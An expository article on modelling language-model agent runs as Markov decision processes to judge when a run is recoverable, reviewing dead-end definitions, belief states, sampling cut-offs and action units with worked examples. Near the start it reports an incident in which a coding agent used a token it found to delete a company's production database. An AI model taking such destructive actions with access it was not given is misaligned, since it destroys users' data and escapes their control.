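# Obstacles to modeling language-model agent runs as Markov decision processes for recoverability analysis

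## What does it mean for an agent's run to be recoverable?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases or calling web services. After each action, it reads the result and chooses the next action. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to success, failure or stopping, and a trace is the record of that run. Agents often make a mistake partway through a run, such as overwriting a file they needed or submitting a form with the wrong date, and carry on. The run is recoverable if some course of action can still reach the goal from the present situation. Knowing whether a run is recoverable helps people decide whether to let the agent continue, restart it or call a person.

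People can easily misjudge whether a run is recoverable, as an incident in April 2026 shows. A coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at the hosting provider Railway. Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately and offered no undo, although its dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action, as Abdelwahab explains in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable. Railway first indicated that it could recover neither the database nor any backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway, which keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not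 a customer has set up any, restored the data within days.

The agent could not recover the run with the actions its token allowed, but Railway's staff had a way to. Calling a run "recoverable" therefore requires specifying who can recover it and with which actions.

### Markov decision processes and dead ends

Researchers in planning and reinforcement learning have precise terms for situations an agent cannot recover from. They define these terms using the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), each giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

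What makes the model tractable is the Markov property: given the current state and action, the earlier past does not help to predict what comes next. In symbols,

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The positions of the pieces on a chessboard almost have this property. A full description must also include whose turn it is and whether the king has moved, since a king that has moved may not castle. The state of an MDP has to include all information of this kind.

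A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. The rule may be random, in which case π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Fixing the policy removes the choices from the model and leaves a Markov chain, which has only states and the probabilities of moving between them.

The central quantity is reachability, the probability of getting to the goal from a given state. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, mark some states as goals and let the process stay in a goal once it has arrived. For a policy π they define Pπ(s) as the probability that a run starting in s and following π ever enters a goal state, which is the sum of the chances of arriving for the first time at step 1, at step 2, and so on. The best value that any policy can achieve is

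P∗(s) = max over π of Pπ(s),

and a dead end is a state with P∗(s) = 0. Kolobov and colleagues were filling a gap in planning theory. The standard model, the stochastic shortest path problem, assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. That leaves no room for a robot that can fall down a staircase, and the basic algorithms fail to converge without the assumption.

"Dead end" is a much stronger term than "hopeless". In a finite MDP, whether a state s is a dead end depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, not on how large those probabilities are. If any chain of possible transitions leads from s to a goal, some policy has a positive chance of following it, so s is not a dead end, even if that chance is one in a million.

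Computing P∗ has a catch that bears on agents which stall. The value is 1 in goal states, and everywhere else it satisfies

P∗(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) P∗(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. But this equation can have several solutions. For a state whose only action leads back to itself it shrinks to P∗(s) = P∗(s), which is as true of 1 as of 0. The correct answer is the smallest solution, here 0, and the algorithm that Kolobov and colleagues describe has an extra operation for getting out of such traps.

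### A damaged file

Suppose an agent has to deliver a correct version of a file and has damaged it. In state A a backup exists, and in state B no backup or other copy exists. At each step in A, the agent restores the file and finishes with probability 0.3, deletes the backup with probability 0.1, and takes an action that changes nothing with probability 0.6. In B no action can restore the file, and the run fails when the agent gives up or runs out of steps.

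B is a dead end: P∗(B) = 0. From A the best policy is to restore the file at once, so P∗(A) = 1. This particular agent does worse. Call its chance of success from A x, and leave the step allowance aside for a moment. Then

x = 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × x,

which gives 0.4x = 0.3 and x = 0.75. The idle steps only postpone the matter. Of the steps that change anything, three in four are the right one. On average the agent takes 1/0.4 = 2.5 steps to leave A, in one direction or the other. An allowance of n steps lowers the chance of success to 0.75 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ), which is 0.48 for two steps and about 0.69 for five.

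### Dead ends as values

A second route to the definition comes from research on intensive care. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied the hospital records of patients with sepsis and looked for conditions in which a patient will die whatever treatments follow. They used rewards, the numbers that reinforcement learning assigns to transitions and adds up over a run. A transition into a bad ending gets −1 and every other transition gets 0. There is no discounting, so a bad ending counts in full however late it comes.

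Under this scheme, a run's total reward is either −1 or 0. Let Q∗(s, a) be the highest expected total after taking action a in state s. Then −Q∗(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending after that action. Fatemi and colleagues prove that s is a dead end exactly when Q∗(s, a) = −1 for every action a. This result depends on leaving rewards undiscounted. If each step of delay shrank a reward by a tenth, a certain failure ten steps away would count as only −0.35, the same as a 35% chance of immediate failure.

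| Agent's action in state A | Leads to | Agent's probability | Q∗(A, action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the file and finish | success | 0.3 | 0 |
| Delete the backup | B | 0.1 | −1 |
| Change nothing | A | 0.6 | 0 |

Changing nothing has the value 0 because the best policy can still restore the file at the next step. Deleting has the value −1, but A is not a dead end because the other two actions have values above −1. From these values Fatemi and colleagues derive a rule for safe behaviour, π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q∗(s, a), under which no policy should choose an action with a probability higher than the best chance of recovery after it. The limit for deletion is zero, so the agent breaks the rule by deleting with probability 0.1. If the delete command failed half the time and left the backup intact, Q∗ would be −0.5 and the rule would allow the agent to choose deletion up to half the time, so the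 rule is a rather lenient minimum standard.

Fatemi and colleagues require that failure be certain, whereas Kolobov and colleagues require that success be impossible. These definitions differ if the agent in B can idle forever. It would never succeed, but it would never formally fail either, so its total would stay at 0 and B would not count as a dead end on the medical definition. Fatemi and colleagues assume that some path leads from every state to an ending, but an agent could still choose to idle. A limit on the number of steps prevents it from idling forever and makes the two definitions agree. The state must then include the number of steps remaining, and A with no steps left is also a dead end, whether or not there is a backup.

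A dead end is also different from the failure that follows it. In Life-Gate, a small grid world from Fatemi and colleagues, an agent that has entered the dead-end region may keep choosing actions for a random number of steps before it reaches the bad ending. An agent in B can likewise run sensible-looking commands for a hundred steps.

### Goal loss

Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, applies the idea to language-model agents that act on files, databases and code. Wang's environment state e includes files, database rows, permissions and running programs. The environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and a command that cannot run leaves the state unchanged. The indicator R(e) is 1 if some finite sequence of actions leads from e to the goal, and 0 otherwise. Goal loss is a step at which R falls from 1 to 0.

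In the file example, R is 1 in A and 0 in B, and deleting the backup is the goal loss. A run can contain at most one goal loss, because R can never return from 0 to 1. If a sequence of actions leads to the goal from a later state, then an agent in an earlier state could reach the goal by taking the steps to that later state and then following the sequence. This makes the notion appealing in practice, because each failed run has either a single step at which the goal became unreachable or no such step.

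In deterministic environments, R and P∗ are the same, since a sequence of actions either reaches the goal or does not. If a live web service or another user can interfere, the natural replacement for R(e) = 1 is P∗(e) > 0. Wang leaves open how to handle such environments and how to estimate goal-loss probabilities from experience. Wang also notes that R is a structural criterion, which neither the agent nor the program calling it can necessarily compute during a run. The founder of PocketOS was in this position and had good reason to think that R was 0.

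Wang's formulas also show that a modest risk per call can make a long task unlikely to succeed. Suppose a task has L consecutive stages, and each call to the agent completes the current stage with probability p and makes the goal unreachable with probability q. The chance of finishing is then (p/(p + q)) to the power L. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, this is the 0.75 found above for one stage, about 0.24 for five, and about 0.06 for ten. In all three cases, the goal is reachable from the start, and a policy that always took the right action would succeed every time.

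### Whether the goal can be reached, and whether this agent will reach it

P∗(A) = 1 depends only on the environment and the permitted actions, so it is the same for a strong agent and a weak one. The value 0.75 for state A is specific to one agent, and another agent's value could be anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent that changed nothing at every step would never succeed from A, but A would not be a dead end, because P∗(A) would still be 1.

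A single success from a state, by anyone using the permitted actions, proves that the state is not a dead end, but no number of failures proves that it is one, because the policy may have caused them all. If P∗ is zero for a failing run, a better model or a larger budget won't help, and only new actions or outside help could. If P∗ is high but the agent's own chance of success is low, the obvious remedy is to replace or re-instruct the agent.

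Experiments on computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard, suggest that the gap between whether an agent can recover and whether it does can be wide. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful runs, kept those whose actions worked every time they were replayed, and then pushed the agent off course at an intermediate point. Agents left to continue as usual rarely recovered. The recovery rate rose more than tenfold when the researchers used a separate policy designed to restore the earlier situation, and gave it a view of the target and some added context. In the cases where only this policy succeeded, a way back had existed that the ordinary agent did not take. In the remaining failures, it is unclear whether a way back existed.

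Bang and colleagues use "recovery" to mean returning to an earlier state, which is narrower than reaching the goal. The agent has returned if the same later actions again produce the same outcomes. A matching screenshot is not enough, since a hidden configuration file may have changed. Returning to an earlier state is often useful, but the goal may not require it. An agent that has emailed the wrong price to a customer cannot unsend the message, but it may still complete the task by sending a correction. Returning also doesn't always help. If the agent needs a backup that was already gone in the earlier state, going back gains nothing.

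### What the definitions take for granted

All of these definitions require a known set of states, a known set of actions, fixed transition probabilities and a test for the goal. The file example assumed all four. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) argues that the environments in which language agents work, such as web browsers and code terminals, output raw text and provide neither states nor a mapping from observations to states, and therefore no transitions between states and no signal that the task is over. The goal test is the easiest of the four to supply, because whoever sets the task can often write one, such as a script that compares the delivered file with the correct version.

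The other three are harder to establish. The set of states is hard to define because the situation of a run includes a whole computer, outside services and all the text the model has read, and much of this is hidden from the agent. A shorter description, such as "the file is damaged", fits A and B equally well. The set of actions is hard to define because an agent can write any text, including a message asking someone at the hosting company whether a copy survives. The transitions may not be fixed, because other users and services change the environment between two identical commands. The agent's own odds also shift with what it has just read and written, so a 0.3 chance of restoring the file at the first step may have changed by the fifth.

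## What is the state of a language-model agent's run?

In the damaged-file example, the state was a single letter, A or B. A real run has no such label, so anyone looking for dead ends must first decide what to count as the state. A usable state must have the Markov property, or any calculation of what can still happen from it may be wrong. It must also be readable from a trace or a machine. Finally, it should recur, because people usually estimate transition probabilities by counting how often one state followed another. Each of the five obvious candidates lacks at least one of these properties.

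| Candidate | Markov property | Can anyone read it off? | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | No | Yes, from the trace | Often |
| Context | For the model's next words, but not for the environment's reply | Yes, if the agent program logs it | Hardly ever |
| Full history | Yes, averaged over whatever stays hidden | Yes, if the trace is complete | Never within a run |
| Environment state | For the effect of a given action, but not for the agent's choice of action | In part | Rarely, if the match must be exact |
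| Environment state plus context | Yes, if both are complete | In part | Hardly ever |

The latest observation is the most plainly inadequate choice of state. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, so an agent gets the same blank reply whether it has just deleted the backup or renamed a folder. A state defined as "blank reply" would recur constantly, but it would group these two situations with thousands of unrelated ones.

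### The context, and the language model as a Markov chain

Apart from chance, a model's next words depend only on its context, which is the text it receives at that step. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of size T, and it accepts at most K tokens at once. The paper treats every string of up to K tokens as a state. Each step adds one token to the end of the string, with the probability that the model assigns to that token. Once the string has K tokens, each step also drops the first one. This gives an ordinary Markov chain with T + T² + … + Tᴷ states.

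With two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The researchers trained a small model of this size on a sequence of 0s and 1s, queried it on the possible strings and wrote out the whole 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities. The table shows which strings can lead to which.

For a working model, the same table is finite but too large to be useful. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000 tokens, less than two pages of text, give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, a model from 2020, has about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero transitions, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. The model can compute any single row of the table, and does so each time it writes a token, but nobody can trace the rows forward through every possible continuation.

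Strings also rarely recur. Until the window is full, every step makes the string longer, so the chain cannot return to an earlier state. After that, any full-length string can follow any other within K steps, because the model gives every token a nonzero probability. No text would therefore be a dead end if the model only wrote text, and the dead ends in a run come from files, services and limits outside it.

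For the same reason, the context cannot serve as the state of the whole run. The chain describes a model that writes alone, but an agent's context also includes the results of commands, which the earlier context does not determine. Two agents can have identical contexts even if only one of their machines has a backup, as long as neither agent has checked. The same restore command then succeeds on the machine with the backup and fails on the other.

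Agent programs also rarely drop one token at a time. Many replace older material with a summary, and some agents write notes to files and read them back much later. If an agent deletes a backup at step 5, its context may no longer mention the deletion by step 80, even though the backup is still gone.

### The full history

*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) defines the state at step t as the complete sequence of observations and actions so far. The next state is that sequence plus one more action and one more observation. The Markov property then holds automatically, since the state leaves out nothing of the recorded past.

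If the state is the full history, no state repeats within a run, and two runs share a state only as long as all their actions and observations have matched. Suppose that at each step, two runs of the same agent have a 50% chance of matching in both action and observation. The chance that they still share a history after 20 steps is about one in a million, so an analyst with a hundred traces will almost certainly find no two alike by then. Estimating transition probabilities by counting would then assign probability 1 to whatever happened next in each trace and 0 to everything else.

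Abichandani and colleagues want to measure how far two runs of an agent diverge from the same starting point, but they note that there are too many possible histories to compute this exactly. So they train a neural network on numerical summaries of the text, which lets it apply what it learns from one history to similar-looking ones. In effect, this loosely groups the histories.

Histories can also hide dead ends. If another user has deleted the backup and the agent has not checked, the agent's history is the same as if the backup were still there. Any probability assigned to a history is an average over the states the run could be in. If half of the runs with a certain history are in A and half are in B, the best chance of success from that history is 0.5, which does not show that half of the runs are in a dead end.

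### The environment state and its edge

The environment state is everything outside the model that its actions can change or that affects their results. Wang's indicator R is a function of this state, which Wang also takes to include cached web resources and available documents. This is the right kind of state for determining whether any sequence of actions could still reach the goal. However, it is not enough to predict the run, because the agent chooses its actions based on its context.

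A 10-gigabyte disk holds 80 billion bits, so the number of its possible contents has about 24 billion digits. The disk rarely returns to exactly the same state, even on a quiet machine, because programs keep adding to logs and updating timestamps. The actions that "changed nothing" in the file example would usually add a line to the shell's command history if they were run as real commands. Most such details are irrelevant to the task, and which ones matter depends on the goal.

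The boundary of the environment is also unclear. Wang assumes a deterministic environment, which suits a local file system, a code sandbox or a fixed database. Wang notes that this assumption fails for a live web service that times out or answers identical requests differently, a resource that other processes are changing at the same time, and a physical device with noisy movements.

Memory outside the boundary that the analyst has drawn is a bigger problem than randomness, which an MDP allows for. Suppose a remote service locks an account after five wrong passwords, and other people use the same account. The agent's own machine looks the same whether they have made no wrong attempts or four, but one more mistake locks the account only in the second case. To restore the Markov property, the analyst has to move the boundary outwards to include the service's counter. By the same reasoning,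 the state must soon include the service's database, the other people who write to it, and the staff who can override it. In the PocketOS incident, the outcome depended on Railway's offsite backups, which lay outside any boundary that the agent or its user could have drawn.

The state also depends on elapsed time. Railway allows a deletion to be reversed for only 48 hours, so a volume deleted 47 hours ago and one deleted 49 hours ago are in different states, even if no file differs. Adding the clock time to the state restores the Markov property, but then no state can recur, because the time never repeats. Recording only whether the deletion is still within the 48 hours allows states to recur, but the analyst has to know that the deadline exists.

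### Environment state plus context

The pair of environment state and context comes closest to a true state of the run. The context determines the probabilities of the next action. The environment state and that action determine the probabilities of the result, and together these give the next pair.

Wang describes agents in nearly this form. The agent's response and next hidden state are drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the request, the current hidden state and the environment state. The hidden state can be larger than the context, because an agent program may keep information between calls without revealing it. Wang points out that the program calling the agent sees only its own request and the final response. A customer of a hosted agent therefore cannot observe the full pair of hidden state and environment state. Someone who runs both the agent and its sandbox can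 checkpoint much more of it, though not necessarily everything.

Adding the context to the state matters for recoverability as well as prediction. Suppose a website displays a recovery code once, the agent reads it, and a later summary of the context leaves it out. The environment state has not changed and a command with the right code would still work, so R is still 1. But the agent has lost the only copy of the code and can only guess.

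### Calling it a partially observable problem

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model in planning theory for situations in which the agent cannot see the state. It extends an MDP with observations. Each hidden state produces observations with certain probabilities, and several states may produce the same observation. A policy may use only the observations and actions so far.

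Within a POMDP, an ideal state does exist. The belief state b gives each hidden state s a probability, based on the history. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s, O(o | s′) is the chance of seeing o in state s′, and the symbol ∝ means that the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an agent with a damaged file assigns probability 0.8 to state A, in which a backup exists, and 0.2 to state B, in which none does. It runs a cleanup script that deletes any backup half the time, so the probability of A falls to 0.4 and that of B rises to 0.6. The agent then finds the usual backup folder empty. The folder is always empty in B, and it is empty a quarter of the time in A because the backup is sometimes elsewhere. Multiplying each state's probability by its chance of an empty folder gives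 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 for A and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for B, so the probability of A is now 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. If a restore command would find the backup wherever it is, the agent's best chance of recovering the file is also about 0.14.

The belief state has the Markov property and, unlike a history, it can recur, because different histories may lead to the same belief. It is therefore natural to call an agent's environment a POMDP, as Abichandani and colleagues do. Their hidden states include "database contents and user preferences", and they use the history in place of the belief.

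A history alone does not determine a belief, however. Calculating 0.14 from the history also required a list of hidden states, the starting probability of 0.8, the script's 50% chance of deleting backups, and the chance of an empty folder in each state. Nobody has such figures for a computer with access to the web, and a user's preferences may not be written down anywhere. An analyst who calls the problem a POMDP has already assumed a set of hidden states, which is what they were trying to find.

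### What can be computed when the state is hidden

Even if someone supplied the hidden states and all the probabilities, whether a computer could determine recoverability would depend heavily on how the question is posed.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a set threshold. Their proof adapts a result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of letters and move at random between a finite number of states as they read. No algorithm can always tell whether some string brings such a machine to an accepting state with a probability above the threshold. If the letters are actions and the accepting states are goals, a string is a plan that an agent carries out without observing anything. The result extends to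 POMDPs with no limit on the number of steps, and to approximate versions of the question.

The difficulty arises because nothing limits how long a useful plan may be. A search through longer and longer plans will eventually find one above the threshold if one exists. Otherwise the search goes on forever, and no general method can determine when to stop it. This difficulty doesn't depend on size, since the automaton problem is already undecidable for a machine with seven states and five letters.

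This result is less of an obstacle for real runs, for two reasons. First, agents usually have a step limit, so there are finitely many histories to examine, although 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations per step already give 10⁴⁰ histories over 20 steps. Second, the theorem concerns the best policy, and with one fixed agent there is no policy to search for. If the agent's memory and environment are both finite, its chance of success can be found by solving a set of linear equations, like the one that gave 0.75 in state A, with one unknown for each combination of environment state and memory state.

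Dead ends raise a much easier question, whether any policy has a positive chance of reaching a goal. When the state is visible, we can answer it by searching for a path to a goal in the graph of possible transitions. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows that the answer is the same when the state is hidden, because an agent that picks every action at random will follow any such path with positive probability, even if it sees nothing.

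| Question | State visible | State hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Can some policy reach the goal with any positive probability? | Search in a graph | The same search in the same graph |
| Can some policy reach it with probability 1? | Polynomial time | Exponential time in the worst case |
| Can some policy reach it with a probability above a set threshold? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |

Whether a state is a dead end therefore doesn't depend on whether the agent can see which state it is in. However, the proof relies on the agent reaching the goal by chance. If there are 100 possible actions at each step and only one sequence of ten succeeds, random choice succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. Most people who ask whether a run is recoverable have in mind a better chance of success than that, and requiring one leads back to the undecidable question.

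The problem is more manageable when the hidden state is revealed from time to time. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) proves that, under this condition, the maximum probability of reaching a target set of beliefs can be computed in exponential time. An agent that can list every file in a sandbox may roughly meet the condition for the sandbox, but not for a remote service.

Answering even the easy question requires the graph, which has one node for every hidden state. When the number of nodes has billions of digits, even a fast search is impractical. People also disagree about which arrows the graph should contain. If a message to the hosting company has any chance of recovering the backup, there is an arrow out of B, so B is not a dead end.

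### Recoverability defined on histories

Some researchers define recoverability without states. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, describe an environment as a rule that takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The rule need not have the Markov property. They write V∗(h) for the highest expected reward obtainable after history h, with later rewards discounted and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An environment satisfies their recoverability assumption if

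max over π of | E under π∗ [V∗(hₜ)] − E under π [V∗(hₜ)] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where hₜ is the history before step t, π∗ is the optimal policy and E is the expected value. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, a limit that policies may approach without reaching.) The formula compares an agent that has acted optimally from the start with one that has followed the worst possible policy until step t and only then switches to the optimal one. The damage that the bad policy has done must shrink towards nothing as t grows.

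Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every step that the correct file is in place. The optimal policy restores the file at once and keeps V∗ at 1. The worst policy deletes the only backup at the first step, after which V∗ is 0 forever. The gap never closes, so the environment violates the assumption. One irreversible loss that the agent can cause early on is enough to violate it, and most ordinary computers allow such a loss. The assumption applies to the environment as a whole, so it does not distinguish a run that has lost its backup from one that still has it.

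Whether an environment passes also depends on how future rewards are discounted. Suppose no damage is permanent and every repair takes ten steps. If each step of delay shrinks a reward by a tenth, a repair loses 65% of the value no matter how late the damage occurs, so the environment fails. Leike and colleagues note that this common form of discounting makes their assumption very strong. They also give a weighting, e^(−√t)/√t, under which the agent looks further ahead as time passes. The same repair then loses about 39% of the value at step 100 and about 5% at step 10,000, so the environment passes.

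Leike and colleagues needed the assumption to prove that a learning agent loses little reward in the long run compared with the best-informed policy. No such guarantee is possible in an environment with traps. They also warn that asymptotic optimality, a standard measure of learning, gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because all actions inside a trap are equally bad and so every action is optimal.

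*Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent definition, which applies to single runs. (The lead author is not the Wang who defined goal loss.) The paper studies harnesses, the programs that split a task into sub-goals and guide a model through them. Its prefix Kₜ contains the task and everything that has happened up to the end of stage t. A prefix is recoverable if some continuation under the remaining sub-goals leads to the correct final answer.

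This definition depends on the plan. If the remaining sub-goals are "restore the backup" and "deliver the file", an agent without a backup is stuck, but it may still succeed with a plan that starts with "rewrite the file from the specification". The definition also requires a single correct answer and a fixed list of stages.

If p̄ₜ is the probability that the run is still recoverable after stage t, given that it was recoverable after every earlier stage, then

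probability of success = p̄₁ × p̄₂ × … × p̄_T.

Wang and colleagues derive this under a condition they call goal consistency, meaning that a run succeeds exactly when it remains recoverable through every stage. Their definitions guarantee this condition because each prefix of a successful run had a successful continuation, and the final prefix counts as recoverable only if the run has succeeded.

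A task's overall success rate is the product of the fractions of still-recoverable runs that each stage keeps recoverable. Traces show the overall rate but not the fraction for each stage. Suppose 65 of 100 runs of a three-stage task succeed. The first stage may have made all 35 failed runs unrecoverable, the last stage may have done so, or each stage may have kept about 87% of the still-recoverable runs recoverable. The final results fit all three accounts. To choose between them, the analyst has to know which failed runs were still recoverable after the first stage. A successful run with the same prefix as a failed run would be evidence that the failed run was still recoverable at that point, but no other run has exactly the same prefix.

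The assumption of Leike and colleagues runs into the same difficulty sooner, because V∗(h) is an average over many futures under the best policy, while a trace shows one future under one agent. In both cases, the analyst must either treat some different histories as the same or save the run at some point and rerun the agent from there many times. Rerunning shows what this agent can do from that one history, but the analyst can't apply the result to other histories without deciding which are similar enough.

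An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how well grouping histories can work when the right state is known. An agent has to reach a total of 100 in an artificial addition task. In one version, the harness splits the task into four stages of 25, each of which allows four draws and accepts any sum from 23 to 27. The weakest agent adds a whole number from 4 to 8 with each draw. After three draws in a stage, there are 5³ = 125 possible histories but only 13 possible sums, from 12 to 24. If the sum is 12, 13 or 14, even an 8 on the last draw falls short of 23, so the stage is lost. The sum identifies all ten histories that are dead ends of this kind.

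The grouping loses no relevant information, because the sum and the number of draws left determine what can still happen in the stage. The same researchers also tested agents on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks with no such sum. There they measured how often runs passed, but not which prefixes were recoverable.

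## Is anything a dead end when an action can be any text?

In the damaged-file example, state B was a dead end because we assumed that no action could restore the file without a backup. But an agent with a shell, a program that runs typed commands, can write any text into any file it has permission to change, including the exact contents that were lost. A 1,000-byte file has 256¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, possible contents, and each can be produced by some command. A policy that typed the right command would succeed, so P∗(B) = 1 and B is not a dead end.

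The same holds for most programming tasks. However badly an agent has broken the code, the correct patch is a finite piece of text that the agent can apply with one command, as long as the repository and the shell still work. The definition does not require anyone to know the patch.

Wang defines goal loss relative to a fixed set of actions and calls a task "fully reversible" if no call can cause goal loss. Many coding tasks are nearly fully reversible when the set contains everything a shell accepts. For fully reversible tasks, Wang proves that reaching the goal with probability θ takes at least θL/q calls on average, where L is the smallest number of actions that can reach the goal and q is the constant probability that a call makes progress. If one command can apply the whole patch, L is 1 and only q reflects the task's difficulty. If q is one in a million, a 50% chance of success then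 takes at least half a million calls on average, even though the goal stays reachable throughout.

### What no command can reverse

Some states are still dead ends even when an action can be any text. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. A full record of that state must exist, whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent could type the lost contents by luck without a record, but the other two conditions would still apply. An agent that has revoked its own access cannot regain it by typing, and if the task was to keep a document confidential, publishing it is a dead end. A forgotten password is not a dead end as long as the service still accepts guesses, because the agent could guess it.

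The definition could include a limit on the cost of recovery. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive", and *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) sets a budget for recovery. Such a limit rules out absurdly long repairs but not the lucky command, which is easy to run and hard only to find. How hard it is to find depends on the agent, so the next thing to try is a definition based on the agent's own policy.

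### Zeros that depend on a sampling setting

A language model gives each possible next token a score z. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more predictable when it is low. An exponential is never zero, so at any positive temperature every finite text that the generation rules allow has some probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* The agent in state B therefore has a positive chance of typing the lost file, and Pπ(B) is above zero.

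Developers usually cut off unlikely tokens before sampling. Otherwise, if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain one, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), and everything after it builds on the mistake. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods give the excluded tokens a probability of exactly zero.

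Suppose an agent has damaged a file whose earlier version is stored in Git, a program that records a project's history. At each step the model begins its command with "ls" (probability 0.50), "cat" (0.30), "grep" (0.12), "find" (0.05) or "git" (0.03). For simplicity, assume that each word is one token, that "git" always leads to the right restore command, that the other commands change nothing, and that the probabilities stay the same for 20 steps.

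| Sampling setting | Chance of "git" at each step | Chance of recovery within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Temperature 0.5, no cut-off | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-k of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first four words have a combined probability of 0.97, so a top-p of 0.95 excludes "git" and a top-p of 0.98 keeps it. Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, which gives "git" a probability of 0.0009/0.3578, or about 0.0025. The file, its history and the model are the same in every row, and P∗ is always 1. Yet an analyst who defined dead ends by this agent's policy would find one in the last two rows and none in the others.

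Common cut-off settings exclude many tokens that people write. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted how often a cut-off would have excluded the writer's token. Top-k excluded about 18% of tokens at k = 10 and 8% at k = 50, and top-p excluded about 8% at p = 0.9 and 4% at p = 0.95. If each token had an independent 8% chance of exclusion, a model could reproduce only about 8% of 30-token passages in full. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions may not be independent, and shell commands may well be more predictable than fiction.

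Cut-offs also matter in training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that top-p and top-k sampling gave the older and newer versions of an open model different action spaces, which destabilized reinforcement learning. The developers saved the older version's cut-offs and applied them to the newer one.

Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible to a model if the model's chance of answering correctly, under stated sampling settings, is greater than some small number ε, rather than greater than zero. An analyst could likewise treat a state as lost when the agent's chance of success is below, say, one in a thousand. A state that only a very lucky command could rescue would then count as lost. But the analyst has to choose the threshold, and test results depend on the number of attempts. On one set of puzzles in the study, a model with extra reinforcement learning solved 28% of questions in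 a single attempt, while the model it started from solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30% and the original solved 40%, so the trained model now seems to be stuck more often.

### A token, a tool call or a whole turn

An MDP also needs a unit of action. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and then two tool calls of 30 tokens each. That counts as 260 actions if each token is an action, two if each tool call is, and one if the whole turn is. The environment changes only when a call runs, so *CAPO* (2026), a training method for agents, treats the complete call as the action and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability of the call. A 30-token command whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a probability of about 0.04. If a sampling cut-off excludes any of its tokens, that exact command has probability zero.

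Which dead ends exist depends on whether an action is a token or a whole turn. Suppose an agent must answer with a single number, the right number is 42, and it has written "5". No continuation is correct, so this state is a dead end when each token is an action. If an action is a whole turn, the state never arises, because the agent writes the full answer in one action. *SeeUPO* (2026) describes a single-turn task modeled this way as a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice and no later states.

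A step limit can also create a dead end, as when an agent has five tool calls left and the repair takes six. If the limit counts turns instead, and a turn can contain several calls, one remaining turn may be enough, provided the agent can write the later calls without seeing the results of the earlier ones.

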